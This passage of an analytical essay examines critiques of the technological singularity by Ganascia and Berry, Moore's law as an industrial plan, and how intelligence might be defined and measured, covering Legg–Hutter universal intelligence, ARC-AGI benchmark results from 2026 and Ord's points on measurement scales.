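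Ganascia has also warned about extrapolation by learning algorithms. He told Froidevaux (2016), in *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique*, that these algorithms can predict very reliably within the range of their examples but become dangerous far outside it. For instance, stock-market models trained on ordinary days fail in a crisis. The same caution applies to a trend line, which is a very simple model. Kurzweil's original argument for 2045 extends his trend line eleven powers of ten beyond the top of the price chart in his 2024 book.

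Leroux and Larivée also accuse advocates of the singularity of contradicting themselves by assuming that Moore's law will continue smoothly and then predicting a sudden break in history. But a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, as when water on a stove warms steadily until it boils. Advocates contradict themselves only if they use Moore's law to describe the world after the break, which is the mistake Yudkowsky pointed out.

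### Can a machine discover anything?

Ganascia distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence" in an article for the UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* issue (2018). One is a scientific discipline that began at a 1956 Dartmouth College workshop and tries to simulate the faculties of intelligence on machines. Its founders conjectured that every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity, can be described precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. Ganascia wrote that in more than sixty years nobody had disproved the conjecture or conclusively proved it, and he called it "open and full of potential".

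The other meaning is an artificial being that competes with humans. Ganascia associated this idea with Kurzweil, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the advocates of AGI. He declined to discuss it because it was, at least for the time being, based more on science fiction than on experiment.

These two positions are hard to reconcile. If researchers might one day reproduce every faculty separately, it is unclear why they could not combine them, and a machine with all of them would be an AGI. Ganascia could reply that the conjecture may be false, or that intelligence is more than the sum of its faculties, but the article doesn't argue for either. He even wrote that machines were already exceeding human cognitive faculties in most fields. His examples included chess, Go and diagnosing skin cancer from photographs, and he noted that computers were proving theorems or helping to prove them.

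Leroux and Larivée attribute a much more restrictive view to the 2017 book, that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes information people already have. When a program detects cancer on an X-ray, they say, it applies medical knowledge that came from humans. Yet in 2018 Ganascia wrote that machine learning was automatically constructing knowledge from huge amounts of data. Either he changed his mind within a year or their summary simplifies his argument.

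In *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, an undated La Réserve Magazine interview given after the book came out, Ganascia said that machines would not start imagining things or writing great novels, because artistic creation involves a sensitivity that physics cannot begin to explain. He said they could still simulate parts of the process. He had worked on a system that improvised jazz by picking out musical elements typical of the style and combining them according to rules, and musicians found some of the results interesting.

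### Goals, freedom and memory

In his 2018 article, Ganascia also argues that machines pose no existential threat because they have technical autonomy but not moral autonomy. A machine is technically autonomous when a chain of physical causes leads from the information it takes in to its decision, without anyone intervening. Moral autonomy would require a will of its own. Without one, he argues, a machine remains subject to the objectives that people give it.

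Even if he is right about the will, his conclusion doesn't follow. A trading program instructed to maximise profit could help crash a market without wanting anything. The singularity doesn't require machines with a will either. Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that design better machines, and they could do this while always following their owners' instructions.

In the magazine interview, Ganascia said he did not believe in a sudden, dramatic moment when machines would seize power. He also rejected technological determinism, saying that what happens will depend on people, who will always keep power over the decisions. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's claim that the singularity is inevitable, but it doesn't make the singularity unlikely, since people might freely choose to build the machines that bring it about. Free choices can also be forecast, as demographers do with births.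 Ganascia's claim that people will always keep this power is itself a forecast, and he offered no observation that would show it to be wrong.

Ganascia had a more specific objection to merging with machines. Asked about implants that would add memory to the brain, he answered that human memory is more than stored information. He said it is spread throughout the brain and is partly conscious, partly subconscious and partly associative. Kurzweil's forecast of brains connected to the cloud therefore requires an understanding of memory as well as cheap computing. Ganascia added that such an implant would be terrifying, since whoever controlled it could insert or erase memories. That is a reason not to build it, and it affects the forecast only if people act on it.

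Ganascia was still drawing similar distinctions after ChatGPT had made AI a household topic. In October 2024 he discussed general AI with the interviewer for Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), who concluded that AGI and the singularity are different and that the conversation had also clarified the notions of intelligence and consciousness. A machine might match people at every intellectual task without setting off an intelligence explosion or taking over, so the arrival of AGI would not by itself prove Ganascia wrong about the singularity.

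### Why people believe in the singularity

Part of Ganascia's case concerns the people who believe in the singularity. His publisher promoted *Le mythe de la Singularité* as a critical essay on a "new millenarianism", the expectation that a new age is about to transform the world. In "The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution" (2017), a review of the book on Le blog de Benari, the neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari wrote that Ganascia draws a striking parallel between the singularity and the monotheistic religions' belief in a better world.

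Scholars disagree about which religious tradition the idea resembles. Critics often describe transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology, as a form of gnosticism, after ancient sects that sought to escape the material world through secret knowledge. *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?* examines this label in relation to the singularity and the rejection of the body. It accepts the comparison with religion but finds gnosticism a poor fit, and suggests a closer match in Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who taught that history was moving towards a new age.

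None of this shows that the forecast is false. Warnings about climate change also involve guilt, catastrophe and the need to change one's life, but we test them against temperature measurements. The resemblance would count against the singularity only if its advocates had no evidence beyond the appeal of the story, and Kurzweil does offer price data.

Ben-Ari adds his own objection that Kurzweil presents evolution as a continuous acceleration, although palaeontologists have identified five or six mass extinctions. He dates them to 445, 370, 250, 200 and 66 million years ago, with a sixth 13,000 years ago, and says they obviously don't fit an exponential function. The extinctions don't need to fit one, because Kurzweil plots when new forms, such as mammals or cities, first appeared, and later extinctions don't change those dates. They do show that evolution depended on accidents such as asteroid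 impacts, which no law of accelerating returns predicts.

Ganascia also suspects the motives of technology companies. According to Leroux and Larivée, he compares those who raise the alarm about the singularity to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts the fires he is called to put out. They report that his explanations include human hubris, free publicity and political advantage for companies such as Google and Facebook. Ganascia told Le Quotidien du Médecin, in *A terme, l'intelligence artificielle se substituera-t-elle au médecin ?*, that his book had warned of the risk from these companies. He told La Réserve Magazine that the realistic dangers are political, because digital technology gives enormous power to forces that, unlike democratic states, do not have to account for their actions.

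These motives can't explain where the idea came from, because Good and Vinge were writing about it before Google or Facebook existed. Ganascia told Froidevaux that his irritation went back to the "extravagant" statements of Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis, who were academic researchers. But motives do affect how much weight to give someone's word. When the head of an AI company announces that the singularity has begun, a listener has good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check. Outsiders can check Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing, and the accuracy of those figures doesn't depend on who profits from them.

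### Moore's law as an industrial decision

In his talk, Berry dismissed the popular version of Moore's law, in which the power of computers doubles every eighteen months, as a media approximation that specialists don't use. The real trend is that the number of electronic components per unit of area doubles every two years. He called this trend "une décision industrielle concertée" (a concerted industrial decision), not a physical law.

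A decision can produce such a regular curve because chip production depends on many companies. Equipment makers, chip designers and computer manufacturers all have to plan years ahead. If they all expect density to double in two years, each prepares for that date, and a company that falls behind loses customers. The industry adopted the trend as its road map and spent heavily on research to keep up. In a history of Moore's law, Loeve (2020) asks whether it is a simple generalisation from observations or a self-fulfilling prophecy.

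Berry's own figures show that the plan worked well. He wrote that the first microprocessor had 2,400 transistors in 1970 and that chips were approaching 30 billion in 2019. That is an increase by a factor of about 12.5 million, or between 23 and 24 doublings in 49 years, about one every 25 months.

If Berry is right, the record is weaker evidence for the future than it seems. A railway timetable is accurate because the company runs its trains by it, but fifty years of punctual trains don't show that the company will still have the money to run them in twenty years.

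Still, planning can't be the whole explanation. By Kurzweil's count, computing was already getting cheaper at a regular pace before 1950, when nobody had a road map for chips. A plan also isn't enough by itself, since airlines could not have doubled the speed of their aircraft every two years just by agreeing to. Chip makers succeeded because their chips were far from the limits set by physics, and the plan helped them improve at a steady pace.

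Berry thought much of this room remained. He said that researchers could already make transistors from a single atom, and that nothing showed they would never make smaller ones. He expected density to double again in the near future. Kurzweil had predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, so Berry was more optimistic about transistors in 2019 than Kurzweil had been in 2001.

Berry expected chipmakers to run out of money before they reached physical limits. Samsung's factory for 5-nanometre chips had cost about $12 billion, and he estimated that each factory for the next generation, 3 nanometres, would cost $20 billion to $30 billion. He expected only two or three places in the world to make such chips. GlobalFoundries, one of the largest manufacturers, had given up on 7-nanometre chips because it lacked the money, and Berry said the obstacle was not technical.

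His numbers also show that transistor density can rise faster than the price per transistor falls. He gave the rule that the number of transistors is inversely proportional to the square of their size, so going from 5 to 3 nanometres would fit about 2.8 times as many into the same area. But the factory would cost between 1.7 and 2.5 times as much. If it produced the same area of chips, each dollar spent on the factory would yield only 1.1 to 1.7 times as many transistors. This is a rough illustration, because factories are just one of the costs of computing and the names of chip generations no longer match real dimensions closely, but it matters because Kurzweil's dates depend on price.

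Kurzweil expects rising investment to solve this problem, so he and Berry disagree about whether spending on chips can keep growing as fast as the cost of making better ones. Anyone can track this in company accounts, but the companies' statements are unreliable. Leroux and Larivée recall that in 2022, when Nvidia and Intel were both launching new processors, the head of Nvidia declared Moore's law over and the head of Intel said a few days later that it was still alive.

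### A computer that is "completely stupid"

Berry's best-known remark is usually quoted at second hand. When the journalist Nicolas Martin opened a round table at the Sorbonne in March 2018, he summed up Berry's thinking by saying that the computer is dangerous "parce qu'il est complètement con" (because it is completely stupid), not because it has any extra consciousness. The free-software association April transcribed the discussion as *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (April, 2018). Berry was not on the panel and Martin gave no source, so the wording may not be exactly Berry's. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist on the panel, broadly agreed but said the remark was not quite true, since AI systems could already outperform people at very narrow tasks.

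In the 2019 talk, Berry explained the idea behind the remark. Software does only what someone has told it to do, he said, so every bug is a human failure. He had once assessed the emergency shutdown software of nuclear power stations, and members of the scientific council asked him for the probability that a bug remained. He answered that it was zero if there was no bug and one if there was, because a program is like a theorem, and theorems don't break down. The danger is that a computer carries out a faulty instruction as exactly as a good one. This doesn't require an intelligent machine, and neither do the other dangers Berry described: pacemakers with thousands of security holes, and a car that researchers could take over through its radio.

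This account fits programs that people write line by line better than programs that learn. A programmer can point to the faulty line in shutdown software, but nobody writes the rules that a neural network learns from examples. Berry acknowledged that scientists had only a very vague idea of why deep learning works. He called its results in image recognition and translation very good but still very far from real intelligence. He did not say what real intelligence is or how to recognise it.

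Berry made a similar complaint about public debate. In the outline of *Où va l'informatique ?*, his 2018–19 course at the Collège de France, he wrote that the media credited AI with miracles or dangers that had little to do with reality. A few years earlier they had said that 3D printers would revolutionise manufacturing, then stopped talking about them. He still described the successes of machine learning as impressive.

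### "Soon" and "impossible"

Although Berry had a low opinion of the computer's intelligence, he refused to set limits on what it might do. After the talk, an audience member doubted that AI could replace human intelligence in many fields, because even a mediocre driver anticipates danger using imagination and emotion, which a self-driving car lacks. Berry disagreed. He thought people were rather unfit to drive, and noted that computers already controlled each wheel's brakes separately, which no human driver could do. He also said it was very imprudent to call something impossible, because progress so often proves such statements wrong. Linguists had thought that no machine could translate properly. Go was thought to be unbeatable until AlphaGo Zero mastered it from the rules alone by learning from its mistakes.

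Ganascia's 2018 article cites Herbert Simon's 1958 forecast that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, and notes that a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess in 1965. Berry's talk doesn't mention Simon and instead uses failed predictions that something would never happen. Chess illustrates both mistakes, because Simon's date was wrong but "never" would have been wrong too, since a machine beat the world champion in 1997.

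They therefore differ about the future. Ganascia has said that machines will not write great novels and that people will always remain in control, whereas Berry judged only the systems of 2019 and gave no date for anything better. They agree that people's decisions shape technology, and both tentatively singled out humour as especially hard for computers. Ganascia wrote that computers could analyse and reconstruct most dimensions of intelligence, "except perhaps humour". Berry said that computers badly lacked humour and that it might take them longest to master. By 2025, humour had helped GPT-4.5 pass as human in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Joking well enough to deceive someone in a five-minute chat is a modest achievement, but Berry was wise to qualify his claim with "perhaps".

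### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make the fluid's speed infinite in these equations, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

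The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although its formula looks much like that of the determinant, which is easy to compute. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

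These results refute the claim that machines only process information people already have, because nobody knew the answers before. Every theorem is already contained in the axioms, whether a person or a machine proves it. Nobody concludes from this that mathematicians discover nothing, so it is no reason to conclude that about machines. The machines also did more than recombine standard methods. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem, contains a completely new construction.

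Leroux and Larivée wrote in 2025 that AI could not make scientific progress by itself. Whether OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes contradicts this depends on what "by itself" means. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, a borrowed method does not supply the proof. People built the systems and decided to run them, but human mathematicians get credit for their proofs even though they depend on teachers and colleagues.

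Ganascia left open the founding conjecture of AI, that someone could describe scientific discovery precisely enough to program it. The proofs support this conjecture in an unexpected way, because machines now make discoveries in mathematics even though nobody has such a description. Researchers trained these systems and only partly understand how they work.

Ganascia is still right that exponential growth in computing power doesn't imply that machines will surpass people. But the amount of computing clearly helped. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in a total of 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work for one agent.

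Berry's judgement that learning algorithms were very far from real intelligence may have been correct in 2019, but applying it to the systems of 2026 requires a new argument. The same is true of Ganascia's remark that AGI belonged to science fiction, which he qualified with "at least for now". Systems that prove theorems make it harder to name an intellectual faculty that machines lack entirely, but they don't establish that AGI exists, since such a system might be hopeless at running a hospital.

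The proofs are not evidence for or against a machine being conscious or having its own goals. A proof checker examines only the proof, which would be equally valid whether its author was conscious, had its own aims or was following an order. The proofs also do not affect Berry's account of Moore's law or show whether a machine could write a great novel.

In 2019, after praising AlphaGo Zero, Berry also pointed out that a Go player can lose and play again, which isn't possible in life. This helps to explain why machines advanced so quickly in mathematics, which resembles Go in this respect when a proof checker is available. A system can try thousands of arguments and discard the failures with almost no loss, and the checker confirms with certainty when one succeeds. A surgeon or a government can't experiment in that way, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence of what machines will soon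 do in their work.

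## Can intelligence be defined well enough to forecast it?

Berry judged that the AI of 2019 was very far from real intelligence but did not explain how to recognise it. People who forecast the singularity need to explain this too. If nobody agrees on what "intelligence" means, the forecast that machines will be more intelligent than humans by some date does not describe a definite event, so nobody could check on that date whether it had come true.

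The philosopher Andler and the cognitive scientist Khamassi write in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025) that people have examples of intelligence but no definition of it. They accept that examples are enough for noticing that a computer can play chess or propose a drug molecule. But they argue that without a definition, nobody can tell whether some of the tasks people do with their intelligence will stay out of reach of machines. This counts against confident sceptics as much as against Kurzweil. The argument is slightly too strong, because a forecaster can take tasks one at a time. For example, readers and translators can settle whether a machine translates novels well by 2030. But anyone who makes a claim about all intellectual tasks, including those nobody has listed, needs a definition, and Good made such a claim.

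The objection combines three problems. People may mean different things by "intelligence". Even if they agreed on a meaning, there may be no way to rank all minds by it. And a complete ranking wouldn't show how far apart the minds are, which a forecast that intelligence will double or explode depends on. Early thermometers had this last problem. Alcohol and mercury expand differently, so two thermometers could both show the temperature rising all day, while only one showed it rising as much in the morning as in the afternoon.

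### What people mean by the word

Hutter cites a collection of more than 70 definitions of intelligence from philosophy, psychology and AI research. Some differences between these definitions matter a great deal to a forecast.

Andler and Khamassi distinguish two aims that AI researchers had from the beginning. One was to make synthetic intelligence, in the sense that a chemist's synthetic substance has the same composition as the natural one. Such a machine would have everything that belongs to human intelligence, including consciousness, understanding and emotion. The other was to make an *Ersatz*, a substitute that does the same jobs by whatever means work. Researchers soon set aside consciousness and the rest, and so gave up on the synthetic version, at least for the time being. Good's intelligence explosion requires only the substitute, since a machine can design better machines without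 thinking as people do.

Another disagreement concerns speed. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same answers but gives them sooner. He suggests that speed and intelligence are different, though he finds it hard to separate them clearly. If everything in a simulated world ran twice as fast, its inhabitants would notice no change. This distinction supports Ganascia's objection to Kurzweil, whose comparisons between computers and brains count only calculations per second.

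### Success in many environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, worked with Hutter on a formal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. Their formula is

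Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has observed so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It might be a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
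- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, between 0 and 1.

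To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs take 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that collects 0.6 in all three scores about 0.24. In the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005), Legg and Hutter accepted that Deep Blue would likewise have very low universal intelligence, because it would be useless outside chess. This fits their view that intelligence is a strong ability to adapt.

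If accepted, the definition solves the first two problems. It gives "intelligence" a precise meaning, and it assigns every agent a number, so any two agents can be compared. It also applies to machines that don't resemble people. Legg explained that he and Hutter wanted a broader concept, of which human intelligence is a special case.

But nobody can calculate the number exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. K is therefore not computable, and *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (2020) objects that anyone using the formula has to approximate it. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter hoped that more manageable measures of complexity would lead to practical tests. A forecaster would also need to know the human score. Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum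 but says he cannot rule it out.

The ranking also depends on the programming language. In the toy example, suppose describing the specialist's environment takes 1 bit in another language, and describing the other two takes 6 and 7. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.31, which reverses their order. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in program length stays below some fixed number of bits, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Hutter calls the definition objective, but that holds only after someone has chosen the language.

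### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks definitions based on skill measure the wrong thing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, summarises Chollet's view of intelligence as capability per unit of input, with inputs including training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. If one player reaches a certain standard at chess after fifty games and another needs a million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in this sense. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, applies the same idea to AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defining it as the ability to learn every human skill as efficiently as people do.

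The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of visual puzzles that an AI system has not seen before. The third, launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions at each step. The player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number needed by people playing for the first time. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

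Machines improved quickly on all three versions. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize. In December 2026 the winner solved 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score for a leading model rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in early July and 30.16 per cent by the end of that month. By September it was far higher, by an amount that depended on the settings. The table combines ARC Prize's published results with the standard-settings scores reported by Faisal and others.

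| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard settings | ARC-AGI-3, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

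Under the standard settings, a model carries only the notes it saves from one request to the next. The provider's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard settings but loses to it under the provider's, so the ranking of two systems can depend on the settings even within a single benchmark.

The settings were disputed in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, but that software written for the benchmark was not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Using such software, Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and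 use it to plan. This brought their score on the public games to 99 per cent without changing the models. A forecast about "an AI" therefore has to specify whether that means the model alone or the model with the software around it.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to being a good resolution criterion, since ARC Prize published the games and the scoring rule before any machine could do well. With its provider's settings, GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks less than six months after the benchmark's launch, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. A forecast made in March that a machine would match people at these games within a year would already have come true under those settings, but not yet under the other group of settings.

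The result doesn't establish AGI on Chollet's definition. The score counts actions within a game but leaves out the text a model learned from beforehand, which Chollet wants to count as an input. A small model might do better on the full definition. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which could represent more skill per unit of input than a leading model's 95 per cent. Ranking the two would require agreement on how to add up training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether machines can invent new ideas. Each version can establish whether machines have certain abilities, but none covers every skill that people can learn.

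Andler and Khamassi consider it certain that general intelligence also requires some autonomy, which they describe as the capacity to set one's own goals and arrange one's actions to reach them. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to find out what the goal is, but the designers set that goal. Success therefore shows that a machine can discover a goal, but is weaker evidence that it can choose one.

### Counting the work machines can do

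A third approach defines advanced AI by the work it can do. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition requires no theory of intelligence, and employers can compare a machine's work with an employee's. Solving puzzles is not enough to meet the definition. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra's scores on those puzzles did not show whether it met OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI had published no result for it on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks.

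The date when a machine outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" can depend on whether work is measured by occupations, hours or wages. Measuring it by value creates a further difficulty, because automation makes work cheaper. Suppose customers spend $60 of every $100 on office work and $40 on nursing, and a machine becomes better than people at all the office work. It now meets the definition of AGI. If competition then cuts the price of office work by nine-tenths and customers buy twice as much of it, spending on it falls to $12 while spending on nursing stays at $40. Office work is then only 23 per cent of the total, so the machine no longer meets the definition, although it has lost none of its ability.

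A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their weights on the day of the forecast. The forecaster must also decide whether the machine has to be doing the work or only be capable of it. A hospital might keep employing people to read X-rays because the law requires a doctor's signature or because patients prefer it. A forecast of capability could then come true years before employment statistics changed.

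### Can all minds be ranked on one line?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. Zoologists have no measure for doing this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which people can't, but it is worse than people at most other mental tasks. Kelly compares ranking species by intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, on which biologists placed fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals, although every living species has been evolving for equally long.

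"Smarter than humans" can be meaningful even though, as Kelly rightly says, there are many mental abilities. If one mind is better than another at all of them, it ranks higher however one weighs them. A squirrel and a human can't be ranked this way, since each is better at something. Good's definition requires superiority in every ability, so it describes a clear event however many dimensions intelligence has.

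Kelly also argues that no such machine will exist. Engineers always face trade-offs, he says, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Evidence can count for or against this prediction. The argument is less persuasive for software than for physical machines, because one program can call on a thousand specialised programs when it needs them. If the whole collection counts as one system, Kelly's specialists could together satisfy Good's definition.

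Results from 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet the same model scored under 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, which ordinary people can play. It is hard to imagine a human mathematician with such an uneven profile. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which is why psychologists can summarise them with one number, but nobody can assume that machines follow the same pattern. However, the gap was much smaller two months later, which suggests that unevenness at one moment is poor evidence that it will last.

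Good's strict requirement describes a clear event, but one that might come long after the changes people care about. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except telling jokes would fail to meet it, even if it ran most of the world's laboratories. A weighted average of abilities would give an earlier date, but people would disagree about the weights. Forecasters have to choose between these definitions, and it helps if they say which they have chosen.

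Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above human ability, and whether people might already have reached it. Hutter thinks there are no good arguments that they have. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference isn't just speed, though nobody can say exactly what it is. If he is right, people can recognise large differences in intelligence without a definition. Without one, it would be harder to say when machines overtook humans than whether they eventually did.

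### How far apart are two scores?

Even a perfect ranking of minds would not show that intelligence was growing exponentially. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, illustrates this with chess. Players' Elo ratings come from a more basic model that gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, and the Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, adjusted to fit an older rating system. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

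Suppose a chess program starts with the same Elo rating as a champion who never improves, and the program gains 100 points every year. If we ignore draws, its progress looks like this.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program playing the same games, but the lead in points rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off like an S-curve. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential, and he thinks general measures of AI progress have the same problem.

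This explains an exchange between Kelly and Kurzweil. Kelly asked for evidence that intelligence, not only its inputs, was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms, so exponential progress in these adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But a level is a unit like an Elo point, and a machine that gains one level a year may be getting exponentially better on some other reasonable scale. Kelly therefore can't infer from a straight line that nothing dramatic is happening. To claim that intelligence grows exponentially, Kurzweil has to say how he measures it. His price curve avoids this problem because it measures calculations per dollar, which can be counted directly.

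Some claims about growth hold on many different scales. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense. The curve 10/(10 − t), for example, reaches infinity at period 10. It equals 10 at period 9, 100 at period 9.9 and 1,000 at period 9.99. The base-10 logarithms of these values are 1, 2 and 3, but they too pass every finite number before period 10. A mathematical singularity on one scale therefore occurs at the same date on every similar scale.

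Growth that is super-exponential on one scale may not be on another. Suppose a measure takes the values 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in successive years. It multiplies by 8, then by 32, then by 128, so it is growing faster than any exponential. The base-2 logarithms of those values are 1, 4, 9 and 16. They multiply by 4, then by 2.25, then by about 1.8, so on this scale percentage growth is slowing down. Two observers using different scales could agree on every measurement of the same machines and still disagree about whether progress was accelerating in percentage terms.

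Ord's result thus shows that one version of the singularity does not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, but hardly anyone defends that version. Far more people expect machine intelligence to grow faster than exponentially for a while and then level off, and whether they are right can depend on the scale. They need to name a scale in advance and explain why it is the right one for the purpose.

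### When an infinite score means very little

The same progress can look steady on one measure of intelligence and explosive on another if the first has a ceiling and the second doesn't. In Hutter's chess example, perfect play is an intelligence of 1, and a program has intelligence t at time t, so it improves steadily until it plays perfectly at time 1. If the program is instead scored by 1/(1 − I), where I is its intelligence on the first scale, it gets 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and its score approaches infinity as time approaches 1. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only a little better than one at 0.998 and is far from infinitely good.

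Hutter's own definition also has an upper limit, because no agent can have a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions but that no computer could run. An infinite explosion of intelligence is therefore impossible on this scale. He adds that a tiny advantage in score might still decide which of two advanced agents survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

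Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which has no upper limit. For a machine that makes a mistake in one hour out of ten on average, the figure is ten hours. It rises as mistakes become rarer and is infinite if the machine stops making them. Ord compares this infinity to what physicists call a coordinate singularity. Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. In the same way, an infinite time between failures just means 100 per cent reliability.

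In a recent example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November, both with the provider's settings. If one divides the percentage points won by those lost, the first model scored 1,999 and the second scored infinity. A graph of that ratio would show a singularity in November 2026, although a very good score at a set of games had only become a perfect one. The benchmark can't measure any further improvement, because a system that needs half as many actions as people gets the same full marks as one that needs exactly as many.

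Ord makes the same point about the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the task. It might still be unable to keep learning from experience, or need far more examples than a person does. Another system might do much harder work of the same kind with less computing power. A system could therefore have an infinite score on a narrow measure and still be less intelligent than a human in many ways.

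### Forecasting an ability instead

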